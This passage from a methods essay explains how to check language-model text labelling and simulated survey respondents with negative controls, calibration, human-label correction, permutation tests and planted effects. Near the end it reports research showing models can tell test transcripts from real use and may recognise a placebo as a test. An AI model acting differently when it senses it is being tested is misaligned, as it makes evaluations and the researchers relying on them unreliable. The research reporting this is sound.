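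The researchers subtracted the human codes from each model's codes and found that, for many of the 19 codes, the resulting errors were related to the parents' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education and income. They also trained small classifiers on part of the human coding, and these classifiers' errors were related to the parents' characteristics for only one code, about what chance would produce.

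One code marked low ambitions for a child's education. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed such ambitions significantly more often than their neighbours, and the child's sex made no significant difference. ChatGPT's codes showed no significant difference for refugees but significantly more low ambitions for sons than for daughters. An analyst who relied on ChatGPT's codes would have missed a real difference and reported a false one. ChatGPT also found secular aspirations three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them 1.2 times as often.

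Hiding the group name would probably not have prevented this. The published example prompt contains nothing about the parent except the exchange to be coded, so the models were apparently reacting to what people said or how they said it. Ashwin and colleagues conclude that researchers who need human codes to check for bias may as well train a small classifier on them. Researchers do still need human codes for that check, but the case for training a classifier depended on a large accuracy gap (97% against 91% for ChatGPT) that newer models may well have closed.

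### Do newer models still make such errors?

No one seems to have repeated the test on these interviews with current models. Nakamura and colleagues found good agreement between human coders and models as recent as GPT-5.5, but that agreement doesn't show whether the errors were more common in some groups' texts.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a more direct test. A model predicted the labels that individual people had given to texts, and its error rate was compared across demographic groups of the raters, not of the texts' writers. None of the 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was in one dataset where the model was wrong for 38% of the labels from Black raters and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. Some tests could easily have missed a gap of that size, because they included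 groups with as few as 30 labels.

Conclusions can also depend on which model assigns the labels. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, three frontier models used the same rubric to rate how exposed jobs are to AI, and their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimated county-level effect of exposure was either negative and significant or positive and not significant, depending on the model.

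### Scoring something that cannot differ

An analyst can use a negative-control outcome, a property known not to differ between the groups, to check for differential errors without human labels. The model scores this property in the same way as the property being studied, and any difference beyond chance must come from the model's errors. The flu vaccine studies used injuries as their negative-control outcome.

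The true rates of most properties of texts are unknown, but an analyst can sometimes fix them in advance by choosing which texts to include. Suppose a bank's customers tick a box to show whether their comment is about the app or a branch. The analyst draws 500 app comments and 500 branch comments from each of two age groups, younger and older customers, so the true share of app comments is 50% in both. The model then labels each comment without seeing which box was ticked. If it labels 50% of the younger customers' comments and 43% of the older customers' comments as being about the app, its errors depend on age.

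This control may still miss the error that matters, because a model that easily recognises the word "branch" can fail to recognise sarcasm. A control closer to anger would use star ratings, with equal numbers of one-star and five-star reviews from each age group. But older customers may be quicker to give one star, in which case their one-star reviews would be less angry and a reported difference in anger would be correct. The more closely a control resembles the construct being measured, the harder it is to be sure that the groups don't differ on it.

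In a randomised trial, answers written before the treatment are a poor control, because random assignment balances the model's errors on them between the groups. Answers written afterwards about something the treatment could not change are better. For example, if a training course led people to write more formally, and the model catches fewer complaints in formal language, it could find fewer complaints in the trained group's answers even about a topic the course could not affect.

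Like a run on shuffled data, such a control must repeat the whole analysis, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out. If the analyst chose the anger prompt from ten versions because it gave the clearest difference, they must choose the control prompt from ten versions in the same way.

### Empirical calibration

A single control outcome can reveal a bias, but it gives little idea of how much the bias varies from one outcome to another, so epidemiologists use many. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) applied three common study designs to drugs not believed to cause the harm in question, either liver injury or stomach bleeding. At the 0.05 threshold, 50% of these negative controls were significant with one design and 72% with each of the other two.

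Their method, called empirical calibration, treats the bias of each estimate as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The analyst estimates both from the negative controls, after allowing for sampling error. If y is the new estimate and τ its standard error, the usual test statistic is y/τ. The calibrated one is

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

The numerator subtracts the average bias. The denominator adds the uncertainty about how far this particular estimate's bias is from the average.

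OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of p-values*, a guide from a research network that studies health data, tests whether the antidepressant sertraline causes stomach bleeding. Patients seemed to have 2.1 times the usual risk while taking it, with a p-value so small that the software printed zero. On the log scale, the estimate was 0.73 with a standard error of 0.07. But the estimates for the negative controls, which were drugs that don't cause bleeding, had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Sertraline's estimate was therefore typical of these drugs, with a z of about −0.2 and a calibrated p-value of 0.84.

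No published study seems to have applied this method to labels from a language model, though the arithmetic would be the same. Suppose the analyst who found the six-point difference in anger also has the model score 20 control outcomes. The differences on these average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5 after allowing for sampling error. Then z = (6 − 3)/√(2.5² + 1.4²), or about 1.05, and the p-value rises from 0.00002 to 0.3. Collecting more comments would barely help, because it reduces the standard error (τ = 1.4) but not the spread of the control differences (σ = 2.5).

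Empirical calibration depends heavily on the choice of controls. In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) found in simulations that calibration made confidence intervals contain the true effect more often under most kinds of bias. The improvement was small when the controls did not share the bias of the real outcome, and calibration did not consistently bring the estimate closer to the truth. According to *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), the key assumption is that the biases follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance the analyst can estimate correctly.

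With text labels, the control outcomes should also be about as common as the construct. If a model detects 90% of true cases in one group and 70% in the other, it creates a false difference of six points between the groups when 30% of the texts in each are true cases, but only one point when 5% are. Twenty rare control outcomes would therefore make the bias for a common construct look much too small.

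### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

Human labels allow an analyst to estimate the bias for the construct itself. People label a random sample from each group without knowing which group a text comes from, and the analyst uses the model's errors in that sample to correct its result for the whole group:

corrected rate = model's rate in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

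In the anger example, the average correction is −0.5 points for group A and +5.5 points for group B. Both corrected rates are then 30%, apart from chance variation. This kind of correction is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference.

Design-based supervised learning extends it to regressions by replacing each label with

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's label, Y the human one, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. If people label a tenth of the texts, each error they find counts ten times, to stand for the errors in the texts nobody checked. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates free software for both methods, the packages ppi_py and dsl.

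The correction removes the bias at the cost of precision. These are the results for the anger example, with 2,000 comments per group, of which people label 200:

| Labels used | Average error in the difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 6 points | ±2.8 points |
| Human sample only | 0 | ±9.0 points |
| Model, corrected with the human sample | 0 | ±6.4 points |

The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 400 human labels per group, so adding the model's labels improves precision as much as doubling the human sample would. Even so, the analyst would detect a real six-point difference a little less than half the time, up from about a quarter with the human sample alone.

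This gain depends on the model's accuracy. When a construct is present in 30% of texts, the simple correction becomes less precise than the human labels alone once the model mislabels more than about 21% of the texts. Confidence-driven inference, a related method, avoids much of this loss by estimating how much weight to give the model's labels. It also has people check more of the texts that the model is likely to mislabel.

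Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a rate of about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, with the same number of human labels, achieved the intended 5%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced the rate considerably. But the corrected methods missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the error rate by only about 4 percentage points.

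That ranking somewhat favours human labels, because the study also uses them to define the right answer. The models were weaker than current ones, and the correction is more worthwhile when the model is more accurate. Still, an analyst who can afford 1,000 human labels should check whether the model adds enough precision to be worth using.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that without a validation sample, researchers cannot assess a model's errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends having experts label 5–10% of the texts. However, the number of labelled texts matters more than the percentage, because 10% of 300 survey answers is only 30, which may not include a single case of a rare construct.

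The sample must be random, with a known probability of selection for every text. If coders skip the long comments, the correction cannot account for the model's errors on them. The human labels must also be right. If the coders miss sarcasm in group B as often as the model does, the correction will leave the false difference in place.

Some texts have no single right label. In the seven studies where human coders agreed best, Nakamura and colleagues' models agreed with a third coder on about 89% of the texts when the other two agreed, but on only 66% when they disagreed. The researchers propose calculating each rate twice, once with all ambiguous texts counted as negative and once with all of them positive. If 10% of the comments in each group are ambiguous and the clear ones alone give a difference of six points, the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to 16 points. These limits are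 pessimistic, because the difference reaches them only if every ambiguous comment in one group is angry and every one in the other is calm.

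## Placebo tests of simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies use language models to simulate survey respondents instead of recruiting people. A program gives the model a profile, such as a 46-year-old manager with a university degree, and asks it to answer a questionnaire as that person would. It stores the answers as a row of data and repeats this for hundreds of other profiles. The analyst can run the usual regressions on these simulated respondents, but any relation in the data comes from the model and the prompt.

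### Why simulated answers are too closely related

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey and compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The profile accounted for 19% of the variance in the respondents' answers, but 70% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models mostly gave the answer typical of the profile, whereas real people with the same profile disagree for reasons it doesn't contain.

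This can turn a weak relation into a strong one. Suppose a profile feature such as education raises the answers to two questions and explains the same share of the variance in each, while the other influences on the two answers are unrelated. The correlation between the answers then equals that share. If education explains 19% of the variance among people and 70% in the simulation, the correlations are 0.19 and 0.70. In a sample of 100, the first is not quite significant (p = 0.06), while the second is highly significant. Differences between groups can be exaggerated in the same way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) that models made the gaps between population segments two to four times too large.

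The results can also depend on how many respondents the model simulates in each request. To save money, some researchers have the model answer for many respondents in one request, so it sees the earlier answers while it writes the later ones. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, compared this with one request per respondent. The average strength of 171 correlations was 0.19 among people. For the model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.36 with one respondent per request and 0.46 with ten. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.36 with one and 0.60 with ten.

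Robinson then supplied the first nine respondents' answers and let the model write only the tenth's. When the people among the nine who weighed more for their height also sat more, the two measures correlated at 0.96 among Qwen's new respondents. When Robinson reversed the pairing of the same values, so that those people sat less, the correlation was −0.67. A chance pattern in the first few answers could therefore spread through the rest of a batch. Hiding the earlier answers from the model made the correlations more accurate but the distributions of single answers slightly worse.

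### Seven chains of influence

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a negative control on simulated data. They started from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. In the human data, people who welcomed change were more engaged, and more engaged people rated their own performance higher. The indirect effect of attitude on performance through engagement is the effect of attitude on engagement multiplied by the effect of engagement on performance, with attitude held constant. Here it was 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

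The researchers had 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answer the same 68 questions for 100 of the employees. The models received each person's age, job and similar details, but none of their answers. All but one reproduced the direction of the chain. Their median indirect effect was 0.42, more than 2.5 times the human effect.

For the control, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew seven other chains from the same scales. They counted a chain as absent among people if its confidence interval included zero and its effect was smaller than 0.10 in either direction. They counted a model as producing the chain if the interval excluded zero and the effect was larger than 0.10.

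| Chain | Effect among people | Effect in all models' data together | Models that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | 0.092 | 0.218 | 20 of 37 |
| Overall attitude to change → task performance → absorption in work | 0.015 | 0.075 | 17 of 37 |
| Task performance → readiness to act on change → counterproductive behaviour | −0.017 | −0.111 | 14 of 37 |
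| Dedication → readiness to act on change → task performance | 0.040 | 0.126 | 10 of 37 |
| Feelings about change → counterproductive behaviour → readiness to act on change | −0.025 | −0.032 | 6 of 37 |
| Feelings about change → task performance → readiness to act on change | 0.011 | 0.061 | 5 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → task performance | 0.049 | 0.228 | 4 of 37 |

The median model produced two of the seven chains, and GPT-5.4-mini produced six. If none of the effects existed and each test had a 5% false positive rate, a model would produce 0.35 chains on average.

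Four chains also appeared when the researchers combined all 3,673 simulated respondents, but the combined figures are harder to interpret. The last chain has the largest combined effect in the table, although only four models produced it individually. Part of that effect probably comes from differences between models. If one model gives high answers on all three scales and another gives low ones, combining their data creates a correlation that neither model's data contain.

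### Less variation, but little extra agreement

Within one questionnaire, the simulated respondents varied their answers less than people did, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19. They chose the ends of the scale less often and the midpoint more often. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the inflated correlations to this narrow range, but a narrow range alone does not raise correlations. Halving every respondent's distance from the average, for example, would leave all correlations unchanged. Correlations rise when the variation specific to each question shrinks more than the variation that questions share.

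The models seem to have inferred answers to the statement "I don't like changes" from one detail in the profile, how relevant the person considered the changes at their workplace. The correlation between that detail and the answers was −0.72 for the models but only −0.14 for the employees. The models' answers barely correlated with those of the people they were simulating (0.05). If a model infers many answers from the same detail, those answers will be related to one another even when people's are not.

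Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, explains much less. It was stronger in 29 of the 37 models than in people, but by only 0.24 standard deviations on average. Also, a shift that applied equally to every respondent would not create correlations.

The models did not produce a spurious relation for every attribute. Changing only the gender in a profile shifted the answers by 0.06 standard deviations on average, and men and women in the real survey did not differ significantly. Switching the job between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49, close to the real difference of 0.46.

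### Absent, or too weak to detect?

A non-significant effect among 263 people is weaker evidence that an effect is absent than a placebo dataset, in which the analyst has removed the effect. The chain that most models produced had a human estimate of 0.092, just under the cut-off. In all seven rows, the models' combined effect has the same sign as the human estimate. If the true effects were zero, the human signs would be random, and seven matches would have a probability of 1 in 128. The real probability is higher because the chains share scales, but the models seem likely to have exaggerated some real but weak relations. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes this kind of result more carefully, as significant effects "where the human estimates do not reach significance".

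Large replication studies provide better evidence that an effect is absent. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used language models to simulate participants in studies that other researchers had already repeated with people. The models seldom reproduced effects that had failed to replicate. This is the best evidence that simulated samples can pass a negative control, although the models' training data may have included reports of the failed replications.

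### A permutation test for reworded messages

Companies also use simulated respondents to choose between two messages. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had simulated shoppers read a customer's request for sneakers or boots and say whether they were interested in buying the product themselves. Models react to small changes in wording, so the researchers wrote many versions of each request, such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers".

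An analyst would normally compare the two messages shopper by shopper. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each message and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each preference. Both tests assume that the shoppers are independent. But all the shoppers see the same wordings, and one wording can happen to raise the interest that the model reports for all of them.

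Suppose the analyst pairs each wording of message A with one of message B. If the pairs' shared effects have variance σ²_w and the remaining variation for each shopper and pair is independent with variance σ²_e, the average difference over N shoppers and M pairs has variance

σ²_w / M + σ²_e / (N × M)

Adding shoppers reduces only the second term. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test don't account for the first, so they become more misleading as the number of shoppers grows. Helm and Priebe's paper models this problem with the same wording effect for both messages, which would cancel out, but the problem arises because the two messages are worded differently.

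For their placebo test, they divided 50 wordings of the sneaker request into two halves and treated the halves as different messages. These are the results at the 0.05 threshold for nine models from the Mistral and Qwen families, with 10 wordings per message and five answers to each wording. A tenth model always answered "yes", so neither test could find a difference.

| Simulated shoppers | False positives, sign test | False positives, permutation test |
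|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–32% | 1–8% |
| 50 | 31–71% | 2–8% |

In some larger configurations, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test both reported a preference more than 80% of the time.

The permutation test treats the wordings, not the shoppers, as the exchangeable units. For each pair of wordings, it averages the difference between the messages over all shoppers, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages. Reversing a sign is the same as swapping the labels "A" and "B" for that pair.

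Suppose there are six pairs, and the share of shoppers who say "yes" to A exceeds the share for B by 14, 10, 8, 5, 3 and −4 percentage points. The average difference is 6 points. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences. The average is at least +6 when all six are positive, when only the 3 is negative, and when only the 4 is negative. Reversing every sign in these three assignments gives the three with an average of −6 or lower, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.09. If 35 of 50 shoppers preferred A, the sign test would give 0.007 for the same data.

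With five pairs there are only 32 sign patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five wordings, which an exact version of their test could not produce. An analyst should use at least six wordings, and preferably many more. For a given number of requests, adding wordings increased power more than repeating the same ones.

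A valid p-value still describes only the model. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model preferred sneakers, and Qwen's model of the same size preferred boots.

### Settings that change the answer

The analyst also chooses how much of the profile to reveal, whether to ask the questions together or one by one, and how much randomness to allow. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 combinations of model and settings on two psychological scales that 85 people had completed. One measured belief that the world is just, and the other measured gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation between the scales was 0.26 among people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulated samples. A researcher could therefore have reported almost any relation by picking a configuration for its result, which is another form of repeated searching.

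Human samples this small are unreliable too. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24. The typical error of a simulated sample was only slightly larger, at 0.26. But the configuration that most often had a smaller error than the human half contained no personal details, so it can't have succeeded by simulating particular people.

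Cummins also reanalysed a well-known 2023 study in which GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of relations in a US election survey. The original match was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 with other reasonable settings.

One solution is to choose the settings on half of the human data and test them on the other half. With 500 people from the election survey, the best configuration's match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. This approach failed with the 85 people, where the chosen configuration was almost exactly right on the first half but gave a correlation of −0.02 on the second, compared with 0.36 in the human data.

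### Repeatable samples that do not match people

Repeating the simulation does not solve this problem. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both people and simulated respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*, a summary on their research centre's blog, reports how often each method passed a check of consistency between waves:

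| Source of the answers | Consistency pass rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated respondents written in one batch | 0.59 |
| Simulated respondents written one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of profiles first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The third method was almost as repeatable as surveying people again, but average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 for nearly all the simulated samples.

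Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results show the same gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the most repeatable models, with a reliability of 0.93 compared with a published human figure of 0.78. But both exaggerated the main chain from attitudes to performance by a factor of four or more.

### The case for using them in pilots

The best argument for simulated respondents is that they can still be useful for some purposes despite these errors. Cummins cites a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's simulated treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The model predicted the effects at least as well as human forecasters, although it tended to overestimate them. A researcher with ten possible interventions and money to test three could reasonably use such predictions to choose which three to test.

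Piloting a questionnaire also seems a good use for simulated respondents. If their answers suggest that two questions overlap or that a wording is confusing, the researcher can revise the questions before people see them. A false alarm wastes a little time, but the final results still come from people. Suchecki and Florès support this use, along with comparisons of broad population segments. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such comparisons, at least when the size of a gap matters.

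*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) proposes validating a simulated sample separately for each intended use. This matters even within a pilot, where Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the models adequate for guessing the direction of an effect but advise against using them to decide how many people to recruit. The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a pilot that overestimates the effect by a factor of two would lead the researcher to recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

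## Choosing and sizing controls for one study

A polling firm has asked 2,000 people what would most improve life in their area. Half live in the north and half in the south, and their answers average 30 words. The firm wants a language model to describe how the answers differ between the regions. The study and its results are fictional, but the calculations apply to any similar study.

No single control covers all four sources of false findings. The analyst first splits the answers at random into an exploration half and a held-out half, each with 500 people per region. The model looks for differences in the exploration half, and the analyst tests them on the held-out half.

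| Source of false findings | Control | Result that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | Run the prompt on answers to an unrelated question, and on the real answers with the region names swapped | The model reports the difference without relevant answers, or the difference stays with the region's name after the swap |
| Repeated searching | Run the prompt on copies with randomly shuffled regions | The copies produce as many differences as the real file |
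| Sampling chance | Run a permutation test on the held-out half | The p-value is too high after correction for the number of differences tested |
| Labelling errors | Have people label a random sample of held-out answers from each region | The difference disappears when the analyst corrects the model's labels |

None of these would expose a model that misses real differences, so the study also needs a positive control.

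### Which controls to run first

The analyst starts with the controls that do not use the real regions:

1. Write down the plan.
2. Shuffle the regions in the exploration half, run the prompt and count the false findings. If there are too many, revise the prompt and repeat with new shuffles.
3. Plant differences of known size in shuffled copies and check that the model finds them.
4. Fix the prompt, then run it on answers to an unrelated question under the real region names.
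5. Run it on the exploration half with the real regions, then with the names swapped.
6. Have the model label the held-out answers for each reported difference without seeing the region, and run the permutation test.
7. Have people label a sample of the held-out answers, also without seeing the region.

A shuffled copy contains no information about how the regions differ, so the analyst can revise the prompt in steps 2 and 3 without searching for a result. After step 5, any revision would be a response to the findings. Human labelling comes last because it takes the most work, and by then only the differences that remain need it.

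### How many runs are enough

If the model reports a false difference in a share *f* of shuffled copies, the probability that *n* copies in a row are clean is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a false finding | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
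| 299 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Twenty runs without a false positive can't rule out a model that invents a difference in one analysis out of eight. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), which simulates data to check a statistical method, reports an upper bound of 0.003 on the false-positive rate, rather than a rate of zero, when 1,000 runs produce no false positives.

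One false finding in 59 runs raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-finding rate to 7.8%. Keeping the bound below 5% despite one false finding takes 93 runs. The analyst should choose the number of runs in advance and reshuffle the regions for each run. Running the prompt 59 times on one shuffled copy would only measure how much the model's answers vary on that copy.

The number of shuffles also sets the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.01 with 99. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, used 20 shuffles for one check, so a result had to beat all 20 to reach 0.05. An analyst who tests three differences with Holm's correction needs at least 59 shuffles for any of them to be significant. This isn't a problem on the held-out half, because 9,999 shuffles of the regions take a few seconds.

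### Planting differences of known size

A model that always answered "no difference" would pass every negative control. A real method can also make few false reports but reliably detect only large effects. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a procedure that looks for types of question on which a language model makes more errors. The study shuffled the errors 50,000 times to measure false reports, and a check on held-out data reduced them. But when the study planted a real pattern, the pattern had to raise the error rate by 36 to 37 percentage points, or 46 to 47 in one dataset, for the procedure to confirm it about 80% of the time.

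In the polling study, the analyst can plant a difference without writing any new text. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 exploration answers mention buses or trains. The analyst labels 125 of these "north", along with 375 of the other answers, and labels the rest "south". Buses or trains now come up in 25% of northern answers and 15% of southern ones, a difference of 10 points. Because every answer is real, the model can't use writing style to find the planted difference.

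In what statisticians call the plasmode approach, the analyst plants a known effect in real data while keeping the data's structure. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses this approach to compare statistical methods, measuring false positives when no effect is planted, and recall and precision when one is. The analyst should also record what else the model reports when an effect is planted. Some of these findings may follow from the planted theme. If the theme is buses, for example, people who mention it may also complain more about commuting, but a reported difference in attitudes to schools would probably be false.

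The analyst makes 20 copies at each of four sizes and counts the runs in which the model names both the theme and the right region.

| Planted difference | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 of 20 |
| 10 points | 9 of 20 |
| 15 points | 17 of 20 |
| 20 points | 20 of 20 |

Plotted against the size of the planted difference, the detection rate crosses 80% at about 14 points. This figure is rough, because 17 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. It also applies only to this theme, so the analyst should plant at least one subtler difference, such as one in tone, which may be harder for a model to detect than a mention of buses.

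The held-out test is more sensitive than the model's first reading. For a theme that a quarter of people mention, the test has about 80% power to detect a difference of 8 percentage points, or 9 with Holm's correction for three themes. The model may miss differences that the test could confirm, which is a good reason for the analyst to add a few themes to the plan.

Other detection curves are much steeper. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) planted improvements in the security results of an agent built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A randomisation test, which works like a permutation test, detected 10% of the 1-point improvements, 65% of the 3-point ones and all of the 5-point ones.

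### Obvious structure that models missed

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) repeated an experiment in which the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students made-up data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. The points formed a gorilla when plotted on a scatterplot. Students who had specific hypotheses to test were much less likely to notice it than students told simply to explore the data.

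GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the open-ended instructions. Both plotted the data, reported averages and discussed the correlation, but neither noticed anything odd. When shown the plot as an image, GPT-4o described an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that the data were probably artificial. Neither recognised the gorilla. These were single sessions with models that are now very old.

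Newer models still miss less conspicuous problems. Even the best models mostly failed Posit's bluffbench2, which tests whether they notice hidden data faults. In one case, someone had filled in the cholesterol values from one study site, so those points lay exactly on a straight line among otherwise scattered data. A model got full credit for mentioning the fault unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when asked what it saw in the plot. An earlier version of the plot had a slightly denser cluster of points, which Claude Opus 4.8 consistently noticed. A positive control at only one size could therefore have made the same model look either excellent or useless, depending on the size chosen.

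In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in six public tables and asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them by writing code. A separate program first checked that each pattern was detectable in the finished table. This step is worth copying because it's unfair to penalize a model for missing an effect that can't be distinguished from noise. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality but only 41.9% of questions about how variables affect an outcome. Accuracy on the questions about outcomes ranged from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

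The models answered 51.0% of these questions correctly when the prompt used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described a business concern. "How do the regions differ?" is closer to the business wording, so the polling firm should run its positive controls with the exact question it plans to ask. Jia and colleagues also gave the models precomputed summaries and fitted effects, which raised accuracy on questions about effects to 68.0%.

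### Three reported differences, one of them real

In the polling study, the model reported a false difference in 13 of 20 shuffled copies with the first version of the prompt. The analyst then added an instruction to count before making any claim and a sentence allowing "no reliable difference" as an answer. With the new prompt, the model reported a false difference in one of 59 newly shuffled copies. The prompt passed because the upper bound on the false-difference rate was within the plan's 10% limit. The tests with planted differences described above also used this version.

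On the real exploration half, the model reported three differences. It had reported fewer on every shuffled copy, so the p-value for the number of differences is 1/60, or 0.017. This suggests that the regions' answers differ in some way, but any of the three claims could still be false.

| Reported difference | Also reported for unrelated answers | After swapping the names | Held-out half, model's labels | Corrected with human labels |
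|---|---|---|---|---|
| The north mentions buses and trains more | 1 of 10 runs | Moved with the answers | 32% against 20% (p = 0.0001) | 11 ± 7 points |
| The south mentions housing costs more | 8 of 10 runs | Stayed with "south" | 27% against 25% (p = 0.52) | – |
| The north sounds more frustrated | 2 of 10 runs | Moved with the answers | 30% against 21% (p = 0.001) | 1 ± 7 points |

The model would have reported the difference in housing costs whatever people wrote, and the held-out answers don't support it either.

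The difference in frustration passed every control except the last. Northerners wrote shorter, blunter sentences, and the model labelled many of them frustrated. People who read 200 held-out answers from each region found almost no difference. The analyst should drop the claim, but can't conclude that the regions are equally frustrated, because the margin of error allows a difference of 8 points.

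Only the difference in transport survives. The firm can report that northerners mention buses and trains more often, probably by 4 to 18 points.

### Estimating the cost

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. With prices per million tokens, the cost of a run is

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

The 1,000 exploration answers come to about 40,000 tokens, and row numbers and region labels add perhaps 10,000. A report with some reasoning might take 4,000 tokens of output. Posit's July 2026 article lists prices per million tokens of $10 for input and $50 for output for Claude Fable 5, and $1.50 and $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One run would therefore cost about $0.70 with Claude Fable 5 or $0.11 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

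The study used 79 runs on shuffled copies, 80 on planted differences, 10 on unrelated answers, 10 on the real file and 10 with swapped names. Under the plan, only the first run on the real file counted as the report, and the others were for comparison with the swapped-name runs. These 189 runs cost about $132 with Fable 5 or $21 with Flash. Labelling the held-out answers one at a time, at 500 tokens of input and 20 of output each, adds $6 with Fable 5 or $1 with Flash. Labelling 400 answers by hand at half a minute each takes more than three hours, so people's time could easily cost more than the model.

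An agent is harder to budget for because it usually resends the whole conversation at every step. Twenty steps with all the answers in the conversation would use a million input tokens, which would cost $10 with Fable 5 unless the provider discounts repeated text. Posit found Gemini 3.5 Flash surprisingly expensive to test despite its low prices, mainly because the setup made poor use of such discounts. Measuring the tokens in one trial run is safer than estimating them.

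### How a control can be spoiled

A model may recognise a placebo as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its older ones. The study asked the question directly, so the scores don't show how often models consider it unprompted. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) warns that newer models may recognise Posit's first plot test because it is public and its conversations are unrealistically tidy.

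Shuffled copies of unpublished answers are hard to recognise, but the model may notice a contradiction if an answer names a northern city and carries the label "south". The analyst should therefore replace place names with a neutral word in every file, including the real one, and avoid file names like "placebo_07". As a check, the analyst can ask the model in a separate session whether each file looks tampered with. If it flags the shuffled copies more often than the real file, a low false positive rate on those copies may not carry over to real data.

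A control also fails if its prompt differs from the real one, for example if only the control prompt allows "no reliable difference" as an answer. A short script that changes only the input file prevents this. The script should start a fresh session for each run, with any memory between chats turned off, and alternate between real and shuffled files in case the provider updates the model partway through.

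A subtler problem is that an analyst who keeps revising the prompt may end up with one that passes by chance. Suppose every version has a false positive rate of 20%, and passing means ten clean runs in a row. Each version has only an 11% chance of passing, but an analyst who tries ten versions has a 68% chance that at least one will pass. The remedy is to revise the prompt on some shuffled copies, then measure the final version's false positive rate once on new ones, as in the polling study. The positive controls also need to use the final prompt, since the revisions may have stopped the model from reporting anything at all.

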